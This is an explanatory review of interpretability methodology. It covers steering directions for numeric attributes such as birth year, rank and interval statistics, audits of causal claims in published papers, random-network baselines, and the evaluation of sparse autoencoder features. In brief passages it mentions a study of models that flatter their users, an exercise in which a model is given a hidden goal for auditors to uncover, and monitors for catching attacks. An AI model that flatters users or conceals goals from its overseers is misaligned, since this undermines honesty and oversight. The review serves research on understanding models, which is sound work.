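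In Llama 2 13B, the average correlation was 0.90 for the year someone started work, 0.88 for elevation, 0.84 for birth year, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. The regression's R² was a poor predictor of these correlations, since it was only 0.43 for elevation but at least 0.79 for longitude.

The edits also moved answers about other properties. Averaged over properties, the correlation was 0.85 for the targeted property and 0.58 for the rest. In the smaller Llama 2 7B, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.53, so a "birth-year direction" in that model may be mostly a direction for larger numbers, as Heinzerling and Inui suggest. Some side effects are reasonable, since someone born later usually dies later.

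### One person's answers

For Karl Popper, the paper prints the answers of Llama 2 13B at 21 strengths, scaled to run from −1 to 1. Along the first direction they are:

| Strength of the edit | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| −1.0 and −0.9 | 1815 |
| −0.8 | 1888 |
| −0.7 to −0.4 | 1619 |
| −0.3 | 1883 |
| −0.2 | 1882 |
| −0.1 | 1887 |
| 0 to 0.2 | 1902 |
| 0.3 | 1929 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 1932 |
| 0.7 to 1.0 | 1941 |

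The printed Spearman correlation is 0.91, and recomputing it gives the same value. Kendall's tau-b is 0.79 and Pearson's coefficient is 0.67. Of the 210 pairs of strengths, 175 are in the right order, 19 are tied and 16 are in the wrong order. Fifteen of those 16 involve the three strongest downward edits. When the edit goes from −0.7 to −0.8, the answer rises from 1619 back to 1888. Without those three strengths, Spearman's coefficient would be 0.98.

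Of the 20 steps from one strength to the next, 11 leave the answer unchanged, 7 raise it and 2 lower it. The paper's columns for the second and fifth directions show how differently plateaus and reversals affect the coefficients.

| Direction | Spearman | Kendall's tau-b | Pearson | Pairs in the wrong order | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 16 | 19 |
| Second | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0 | 89 |
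| Fifth | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0 | 27 |

Both rank coefficients put the first direction above the second, although the second never moves the answer the wrong way. The second often doesn't move the answer at all. Every strength from −1.0 to 0.2 gives 1902, so it can make Popper's birth year later but not earlier. It is a better choice than the first for someone who needs the answer never to move the wrong way, but it is unsuitable for someone who needs to move the year both earlier and later. The fifth direction is best on both criteria, but it is also the best of the six that the paper shows for Popper, which have correlations from 0.39 to 0.98.

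A high Spearman correlation doesn't even require a graded response. If the answer changes only once, after a share $p$ of the strengths, the coefficient is close to

$$\sqrt{3p(1-p)}.$$

The value is 0.87 for a single jump in the middle of the range and 0.52 for a jump a tenth of the way along. The average of 0.84 for birth years is no higher than a single jump can produce, although Popper's answers clearly take more than two values.

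Neighbouring edits produce almost the same activation, so neighbouring answers tend to agree whatever the direction represents. A significance test that treated the 21 strengths as independent observations would therefore greatly understate the uncertainty. Using 80 strengths instead of 21 shows where the jumps are but adds no people, so any measure of uncertainty should come from the variation among the 100 people.

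### Inputs that move the wrong way

An average of 0.84 over 100 people could come from nearly every curve being imperfect, or from 92 perfect curves and eight perfectly reversed ones. The second case would be much worse for anyone who needed to rely on the direction for a particular person.

Braun found that reversals were common for steering vectors in Llama 2 7B Chat. The thesis covers 36 behaviours, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later, and measures the logit difference between the answer that matches the behaviour and the one that doesn't. Steering moved this difference the wrong way for about a third of test questions. The share ranged from 3 to 50 percent across behaviours, and from 29 to 43 percent across seven ways of writing the training prompts. These shares count even tiny decreases, and a direction unrelated to the behaviour could be expected to score around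 50 percent, so the vectors for the worst behaviours did no better than an unrelated direction would.

The usual summary, "steerability", hides these reversals because it is the slope of a line fitted to the average logit difference at seven strengths.

Each training question in Braun's study gives a pair of activations, one for each answer, and the steering vector is the average of the differences within these pairs. Braun also found that steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in nearly the same direction as that average. This is an approximate version of the condition in Heinzerling and Inui's definition, so it may be useful to measure how closely a model meets that condition, even if no model meets it exactly.

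*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, a 2026 paper, found that steering failed on about a quarter of prompts at standard strengths. Raising the strength to 8 moved the logit difference almost every time, but the text often became incoherent or went off topic, so stronger edits are not a general solution.

### Straight edits and curved paths

An answer can also jump because a straight line is the wrong path through the activations. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of moving Llama 3.1 8B from one answer to another, using weekdays, months, letters and ages. When the activation was replaced with points on a straight line between the average activations for the two answers, probability jumped between values that weren't neighbours, and sometimes unrelated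 tokens became more likely than any of the values. When the points instead followed a curve fitted through the averages for all the values, the answers changed in order. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar advantage for curved paths when steering the mean of a series of numbers between 300 and 700.

We would expect the answers to come out in order, because a curve from age 10 to age 20 passes close to the average activations for 11, 12, 13 and so on, and each of these should produce its own answer. The experiment is good evidence that the model uses these activations, but it doesn't show that any single readout moves the answer in order, because the direction of the edit changes along the curve.

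For some questions, patching along a straight line is enough to change the model's answer. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B which of two numbers was larger. The activations for numbers lay on a curve, but patching along one direction changed which number the model chose, though not the number's value. When they patched activations from a prompt with 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10, the model answered 3 rather than 60.

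The same division appears in a very small attention model trained to report the largest number so far in a sequence. In *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026) took a number's activation and replaced either its position along the main direction or everything else with the values from a larger number. Replacing the position made the model keep selecting the original number after a larger one had appeared, in 40 percent of the places where this could happen. It almost never changed which number the model reported. Replacing everything else changed the reported number 92 percent of the time and the selection less than 3 percent of the time. A linear probe predicted the number with an R² of 0.981, but its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.216 with the direction that controlled selection.

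A birth-year direction could control the answer to "Was Popper born before Turing?" but have no effect on the answer to "When was Popper born?". A claim that the output moves in order should therefore include the question the model was asked.

### What a report should include

The most useful evidence is the full curve for each input, at least in an appendix, along with the share of inputs whose answers never reverse and the share whose answers never change. Without the second share, a direction that does nothing would look perfectly reliable. The number of strengths tested also matters, because a few values can fall in order by chance. Cacioli tested four and found that the effect changed steadily with strength in the early layers of both models, but four values in random order would rise or fall steadily one time in twelve.

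An effect measured at a single strength can be misleading. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, compared steering in ordinary chat with steering in an agent that uses tools. In all five suitable cases, the agent's response was larger than the chat response at some strengths and smaller at others, and in one the ratio ranged from 10.05 to 0.835. A fitted curve can also mislead. In a case that Pinto excluded, the agent's response rose to 0.995 at strength 30 and fell to about zero at 43. An S-shaped curve fitted through this reversal implied that the agent needed a much stronger edit than the chat model, but the point at which the response crossed one half implied that it needed a slightly weaker one.

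Readers also need to know how large the edits are relative to the natural range of the readout. Heinzerling and Inui chose strengths to cover the range they saw in training, but Popper's activation already lies somewhere in that range, so a large edit can move it outside. The residual stream also carries an edit forward, so adding it in five neighbouring layers could shift the activation by several times the stated amount. This may be why the order broke down at the strongest edits. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that when an edit is extremely large and covers every token, the output of a transformer with the usual normalisation stops depending on the prompt, so the end of such a curve provides no information about Popper.

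Studies should report side effects alongside the main effect because stronger methods often have more of both. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) checked whether each edit spoiled answers the model had previously got right about a third concept. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method that scored 0.56 for moving the intended answers spoiled 21 percent of those previously correct answers, while one that scored 0.16 spoiled 6 percent.

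Finally, researchers should compare the curve with curves for directions unrelated to the attribute. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of models that flatter their users, plots its curves alongside a band from ten random vectors. If the statistic is a rank correlation, the comparison should use its absolute value. A random direction is as likely to lower the answer as to raise it, so the average signed correlation across random directions would be near zero even if each one caused a single large jump.

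Random directions can be too weak a control, since activations may hardly vary along most of them. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) instead used differences between the activations of unrelated numbers, which have the size and statistics of a natural edit. Directions of equal length can also produce edits of different sizes. When an experimenter replaces an activation's position along a direction, the activation moves by the difference between the old and new positions, so *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) reports how far each edit moved the activation.

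### When the curve supports an interval claim

An ordered curve shows that raising the readout raises the answer. An interval claim also requires equal changes in the readout to produce equal changes in the answer, within a stated tolerance and from different starting points. Suppose the readouts of people born twenty years apart usually differ by 2. Adding 2 should then make the answer about twenty years later for both Popper and someone born in 1970, and adding 4 should make it about forty years later. Component E fails this test because moving the answer from 1940 to 1960 takes 7 units, but moving it from 1960 to 1980 takes 20.

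It helps to choose edits in the attribute's own units. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, did this for verb bias, a verb's preference for sentences like "I gave a book to her" over "I gave her a book". They took steering vectors from sentences with 22 different verbs and fitted a regression that predicts the bias from the vector. They then made the smallest edit to each vector that moved the prediction to a chosen value. In Llama 2 13B, changing each bias $b$ to $1-b$ reversed the slope between a verb's original bias and the vector's effect on other sentences. Giving every verb the same extreme bias brought the slope close to zero. This is good evidence that the order of the biases affects the model's output, because the edits rearranged the verbs instead of pushing them all the same way. A test of spacing would also have to check whether moving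 a bias halfway to its target produces half the effect.

As with readouts, a good linear fit doesn't establish even spacing. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reduces a curve to a single slope only if a straight line fits it with an R² of at least 0.90. The curve $y = x^2$ between 0 and 1 would meet that threshold with an R² of 0.94, even though only a quarter of its rise comes in the first half of that range.

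Averaging can also produce a straight line from curves that are far from straight. Suppose each of 100 people's answers jumps by fifty years at a single strength, and these strengths are evenly spread over the range. The average answer rises steadily by half a year per jump, although no individual answer takes an intermediate value. The test of spacing therefore has to use individual curves.

The printed answers can plateau even if the underlying spacing is even, because a model can shift probability towards later years while its top answer stays at 1902. Averaging all possible years, weighted by their probabilities, would reveal such a shift. For yes-or-no questions, the matching procedure described earlier finds the dose that has the same effect as a change of person, so it doesn't require choosing a scale for the output.

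The printed answers for Popper don't support an interval claim even along the fifth direction, where they never reverse. As the strength rises from 0 to 1 in ten equal steps, the answer moves by 0, 27, 0, 28, 7, 4, 0, 44, 0 and 0 years. The strongest upward edit adds 110 years, and the equally strong downward edit removes only 22.

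## What audits of published papers have found

Several of the studies above word their conclusions more strongly than their statistics allow. Two groups have read samples of papers and compared the claims with the evidence to find out how common this is. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) looked for identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for the evidence to single out one causal explanation. For example, if a researcher patches a direction and concludes that the model uses it, they are assuming that the patch did not work through a normally dormant pathway.

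### Ten papers, then thirty

Lin and Liu deliberately chose ten papers, some pioneering and some recent, on circuits, activation patching, sparse autoencoders, probing and causal abstraction (matching parts of a network to the variables of a simpler causal model). One person coded all ten papers.

| Question | Result for the ten papers |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim? | Two explicitly, eight implicitly, none with a stated basis for identifying the cause |
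| Does the main text state the identification assumptions? | None in a section of their own, six in part, four not at all |
| Does the paper test those assumptions? | None fully, three through a partial sensitivity analysis, seven not at all |
| Does it treat a validation metric as causal support? | Five yes, three with caveats, two no |

The last question is about what Lin and Liu call "validation metric substitution", which means reporting a validation metric in place of an explanation of why the result points to the proposed mechanism rather than another. A validation metric, such as the size of a patching effect, only describes what changed after an intervention. The two papers that kept the metric and the explanation separate, one of them by Makelov and colleagues, were both written to show how such metrics fail.

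The line between a metric and a test of an assumption isn't always clear. Lin and Liu list completeness among the metrics and circuit completeness among the assumptions, so a coder could credit a paper for measuring completeness or fault it for substitution. They also make some mistakes about the papers. They criticise the study of GPT-2's name circuit for not engaging with Makelov and colleagues' objection, which was published a year after the study. They describe an early sparse-autoencoder study as being about GPT-2, although it used a one-layer model. Lin and Liu have published their evidence for each code, so others can check it.

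The papers were not a random sample, so the counts cannot be used to estimate how common these practices are. Even in a random sample, finding no dedicated section in ten papers would be compatible with as many as 26 percent of all papers having one. The sample does show that prominent papers using several different methods lacked such a section, so including one was not a settled convention.

Lin and Liu then extended the audit to 30 papers with two coders who worked independently. Cohen's kappa corrects their rate of agreement, $p_o$, for the rate expected by chance, $p_e$:

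$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

| What the coders judged | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Type of claim in the abstract | 80% | 0.56 |
| Disclosure of assumptions | 57% | 0.26 |
| Tests of assumptions | 77% | 0.52 |
| Validation metric substitution | 77% | 0.43 |

The coders agreed on disclosure 57 percent of the time, modestly more than the roughly 42 percent expected by chance. They disagreed over whether an informal remark about limitations counts as partial disclosure. Lin and Liu counted 19 or 26 papers with substitution, depending on how they resolved the disagreements. When another person recoded the 30 papers, kappa against the stricter set of codes was only 0.25 for substitution and 0.08 for disclosure.

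Lin and Liu's coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method. An abstract can't contain a numbered section, so no paper could have received credit for a dedicated section on assumptions. Lin and Liu nonetheless treat the resulting count of zero out of 30 as their most robust finding. The only evidence about main texts comes from the first ten papers. Coding abstracts is a reasonable way to study what someone learns from skimming a paper, and for that purpose 19 to 26 out of 30 is a worrying but imprecise result.

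### Verbs that claim too much

Joshi and colleagues audited 186 claims from 50 papers. For each claim, they compared the level of Pearl's hierarchy that the method can reach with the level that the wording suggests. Claude Opus 4.5 coded the claims first, and seven language models, including Opus, then repeated the classification. The wording exceeded the evidence in 53.5 percent of claims, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 44 to 63 percent. The rate averaged 64 percent for papers on circuit discovery and 35 percent for applied work. It was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't seem to explain the overstatement.

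The result depends heavily on how one reads a few verbs. The coding guide puts "correlates with" at the lowest level and "encodes" and "represents" at the highest. A probing paper's claim that uses "encodes" is therefore rated two levels too high, even if the paper defines the word as Heinzerling and Inui do, to mean that the quantity is easy to extract. When Joshi and colleagues excused 12 claims that exceeded their evidence only because of a conventional verb or the word "the", as in "the circuit", the rate fell to 47 percent. Agreement between the seven models was moderate (0.56 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect), and models trained on the same literature may share misreadings. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the rate as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. The rate is better evidence that about half of the claims invite a stronger reading than the experiments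 support.

### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same problem. They replaced BERT's trained weights with random ones, fed the model 300 sentences from film reviews, and correlated its principal components with whether each review was positive. Several correlations were significant at the 5 percent level, and a simple probe also did better than guessing.

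Correcting for the number of tests would deal with those correlations. The harder cases are results that are far better than chance but no better than the same analysis gives on a random network. To detect these, Méloux and colleagues repeat the whole analysis on $B$ random networks and calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B+1}.$$

With 20 random networks the smallest possible value is 0.048, so even a small number can be enough for a test at the 5 percent level. They used 100 in each of three experiments:

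- For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks.
- For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers were.
- For the latitude and longitude of places, they used the small language model Pythia-160M and kept its trained token vectors while randomising the later layers. A linear probe on the token vectors alone already had an R² of about 0.45. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the end of the network. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference in the final layers was about 25 standard deviations.

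A gain of many standard deviations, as in the last result, can still add little to R². Random networks that share the same token vectors all score about the same, so the standard deviation is small. Most of what the probe read was available before the model did any processing. Anyone who reports an R² for birth years could run the same comparison to see how much of it comes from the names.

A trained network that does no better than a random one may still contain the information. For example, the words of a review reveal its sentiment, and random layers preserve much of that information. The comparison tests what training the layers added, which is often what a paper makes claims about.

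Other null models test other claims. Randomising one block of layers tests what that block contributes, and a partly trained model tests when something was learned. Méloux and colleagues also suggest rotating the activations at random. A linear probe's weights can be rotated to match, so its score won't change. This null is therefore useful only for claims about individual neurons or other fixed axes. For a claim about order, the null has to keep neighbouring values similar, as the random walk does.

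Researchers have obtained plausible results from random networks with many methods, including maps of important pixels, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and causal abstraction. But comparing a trained network with a random one can also support a method. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes sparse autoencoders trained on a chess-playing model. Features from the best autoencoders reconstructed the board position with a score of 0.85, while features from a random network scored 0.01. On the same random network, though, a probe for whether a player may still castle scored 0.89, because castling rights are closely related to how many moves the players have made.

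### Several explanations that fit equally well

Null models can't help choose between explanations when the trained network itself supports more than one. In a small example from Méloux and colleagues, a network copies a yes-or-no fact, such as whether someone was born after 1940, into two units, A and B, and answers "yes" if either is on. Researchers often test a proposed circuit by switching off everything outside it. A alone, B alone, and the two together all pass this test perfectly. Testing the network on more people won't separate these three explanations, and preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A and B.

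Setting one unit at a time distinguishes the candidate circuits. If we force A on for someone born in 1900, the network wrongly answers "yes", which a circuit with only B cannot explain. Forcing B on rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, so only the circuit with both units fits both results.

Méloux and colleagues therefore propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure errors. The best explanation $e$ is the one with the lowest average error,

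$$L(e) = E_q\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\big],$$

where $q$ is a question and $D$ measures the error. They would report the error that remains, the uncertainty, the comparison with null models, and every explanation that fits equally well.

A researcher could still choose questions that favour a preferred explanation, but readers could see the choice. Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work and don't expect every paper to write out the formula. The null models are the easiest part to adopt because many require no retraining.

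### Scores for feature descriptions

Researchers can score a sparse autoencoder's features automatically by having a language model read texts on which a feature is active and write a description, such as "dates in the twentieth century". A model then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in new text. A high score supports the claim that the description predicts when the feature is active. Papers often go further and say that the feature represents the concept, or that the autoencoder has discovered the concepts used by the model under study.

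Shi and colleagues report a control that weakens the second step. Korznikov and colleagues froze part of the autoencoder at its random starting values, or kept its directions close to those values, and trained only the rest. The descriptions of the resulting features scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 after normal training. Most of the score therefore doesn't depend on having learned the right directions, although this isn't a fully random baseline because some parts of the autoencoder still learned.

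People can also find patterns along directions chosen at random. In an earlier study of BERT, annotators looked for a common pattern in the sentences with the highest readouts. They found one in 80 percent of the sets from the model's own coordinates and 82 percent of those from random directions, but in only 14 percent of sets of random sentences. The sentences at the far end of any direction tend to resemble one another. A single coordinate also received three confident but contradictory descriptions when the sentences came from different collections of text.

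*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of 138 studies. It grades a feature's description as weakly supported if it rests on selected examples and moderately supported if it predicts the feature's activity on unseen text. The top grade requires that the description also survive hard counterexamples and distinguish the feature from similar ones.

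None of this tests whether a feature's readout preserves order. A feature that is active only for people born between 1950 and 1970 could have an excellent description and a high score, even though its readout rises and then falls as birth year increases.

### Reconstruction and faithfulness scores

Researchers also score an autoencoder by how much of the variance in the activations its features reproduce. In one of Korznikov and colleagues' tests, the activations were sums of 3,200 known directions. Two types of autoencoder reproduced about 67 percent of the variance, but only three of the true directions lay within 37 degrees of a learned one. A fairly high reconstruction score therefore doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the true directions. Such failures are avoidable, since another type recovered 99.9 percent of the directions in the same setting.

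An autoencoder can reconstruct its input perfectly and still contain a misleading feature. Suppose one feature stands for words that begin with S and another for the word "short". The autoencoder can add the first direction to the second, so that the "short" feature supplies both. The S feature can then be inactive on "short" without making the reconstruction less accurate. Training favours this because it rewards using fewer features at a time. Shi and colleagues cite a case in Gemma 2 2B, where a feature for words beginning with S was inactive on "short". If the same thing happened with birth years, a readout that otherwise rose steadily could drop to zero for a few years that had their own features.

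A faithfulness score measures how much of the model's behaviour remains when only the proposed circuit is active. It comes closer to supporting a causal claim, but the score depends on which circuit is tested. In a study of subject-verb agreement, circuits of about 100 features accounted for most of a small model's behaviour, but the smaller circuits that the researchers interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

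Some methods also include error terms, which carry whatever the features fail to reproduce. Because of these terms, one replacement for an 18-layer model gives exactly the same output as the original on any single prompt, so the claim that it reproduces the model's output is true by construction. In that replacement, 39 percent of the influence, weighted by strength, ran along paths through error terms that nobody had interpreted.

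Lamsiyah and colleagues show that even a perfect patching score can be misleading. In their example, which works like network P, the patch recovers 100 percent of the difference in output between two inputs, but through a normally dormant unit. The unit that usually produces the difference is unchanged. Patching this direction therefore changes the output even though the model doesn't use the direction to produce it.

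### Proposed remedies

Lin and Liu want papers to follow a convention from econometrics, where authors who claim a causal effect state the assumptions behind it. Authors would state in the abstract whether their claim is causal and, if so, name their identification strategy. They would list their assumptions in a numbered section of the main text. They would test each core assumption, show how much the conclusion depends on it, or say what finding would count against it. They would also discuss how the conclusions change if an assumption fails. For example, researchers who patch a birth-year direction might list the assumption that the patch does not open a dormant pathway, and test it by also patching the whole component.

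Shi and colleagues instead grade claims about a feature on six levels.

| Level | What someone must show, with birth year as the example |
|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some decoder predicts birth year from the activation better than a prediction made without it |
| 2. Accessibility | A decoder of a stated type predicts it with an R² above a stated value |
| 3. Identification | The method recovers the feature's actual direction, apart from its sign and scale |
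| 4. Functional substitution | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the activation |
| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes the answer through the claimed pathway |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation predicts the results of experiments to which nobody fitted it |

The levels aren't strictly ordered. A probe can reach the second level without the third, and a replacement with many error terms can reach the fourth without the sixth.

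The two proposals would prevent different mistakes. The levels stop authors from citing a probe's R² to support the word "uses", but don't require them to say which assumptions connect an experiment to the fifth level. Lin and Liu's list does require this, though they acknowledge as a weakness that authors could paste in a standard paragraph. The levels are easier to apply to a single sentence, and a reviewer could ask for both.

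*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to check whether a written explanation of a circuit gives evidence for each point on a checklist. The tool would be cheap to run, but the moderate agreement between models in Joshi and colleagues' audit suggests that its verdict would sometimes depend on which model was used. It also checks only whether the explanation cites evidence, which may be weak.

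### Do useful tools need any of this?

Neel Nanda and others argued in 2025 that interpretability can matter a great deal without full understanding. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes this pragmatic approach, in which researchers should choose measurable proxy tasks that resemble the problems they eventually need to solve. In one such task, researchers gave a model a hidden goal, and other teams had to discover it by examining the model.

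A monitor that catches cyberattacks is useful whether or not the model uses the monitored direction, and Lamsiyah and colleagues agree that a feature can still be useful for control after its mechanistic interpretation has failed. Practical tests can also reveal weaknesses that are not apparent from descriptions. Shi and colleagues review a steering comparison, scored from 0 to 2, in which prompting the model scored 0.894 and sparse-autoencoder features scored 0.165. A later study closed much of the gap between the sparse-autoencoder features and another method by selecting the features better, though prompting still did best.

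Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is informative only if it carries over to the real task, so the evidence must rule out other explanations that would succeed on the proxy and fail later. They point to probes on autoencoder features that failed when the data changed. That risk is real, but a developer can also guard against it without full identification, by testing a monitor on new kinds of attack, retesting it regularly and comparing it with a simpler baseline. Identifying a mechanism on one set of prompts also doesn't guarantee that it will operate on others.

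The pragmatic argument therefore works for tools but not for descriptions of the model. A developer who claims that "this monitor catches 90 percent of attacks in our tests" needs a representative test, a measure of uncertainty and a baseline. Méloux and colleagues are right to insist on the last two, since a benchmark without them can reward a spurious finding. Usefulness cannot replace the missing evidence for a claim such as "the model computes birth year here". Lin and Liu accept this distinction, because their rule applies only to papers that use causal language.

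### Order and spacing in these schemes

None of these schemes separates ordinal from interval claims. Joshi and colleagues' coding guide puts every correlation at the lowest level, whichever coefficient the paper reports. Lin and Liu's assumptions are about causes, and Lamsiyah and colleagues' evidence grades don't cover the spacing between values.

Joshi and colleagues come closest to Stevens's classification of scales when they suggest that a representation must be identified only up to certain transformations, which depend on its use. For binary classification they propose affine transformations, the many-dimensional version of $ax+b$. They don't include the increasing transformations that define an ordinal scale, although identification up to an increasing transformation would be enough for comparing a single readout with a threshold.

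The second of Shi and colleagues' levels could make the distinction with a small change, because it already asks authors to state the type of decoder. They discuss linear decoders and several more flexible types, but not decoders that may only rise. Here is the best R² for predicting birth year from a single readout of three of the invented components:

| Component | Any function | Any function that never falls | Straight line |
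|---|---|---|---|
| A (3, 1, 5, 2, 4) | 1 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| B (1, 2, 3, 10, 30) | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| C (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A score of 1 in the first column means the year can be read from the component. A 1 in the second column means the readout keeps the years in order, and a 1 in the third means it also keeps their spacing. The comparison works only if the researcher fixes the readout beforehand, because a linear decoder given a whole activation with enough coordinates could score 1 for all three components.
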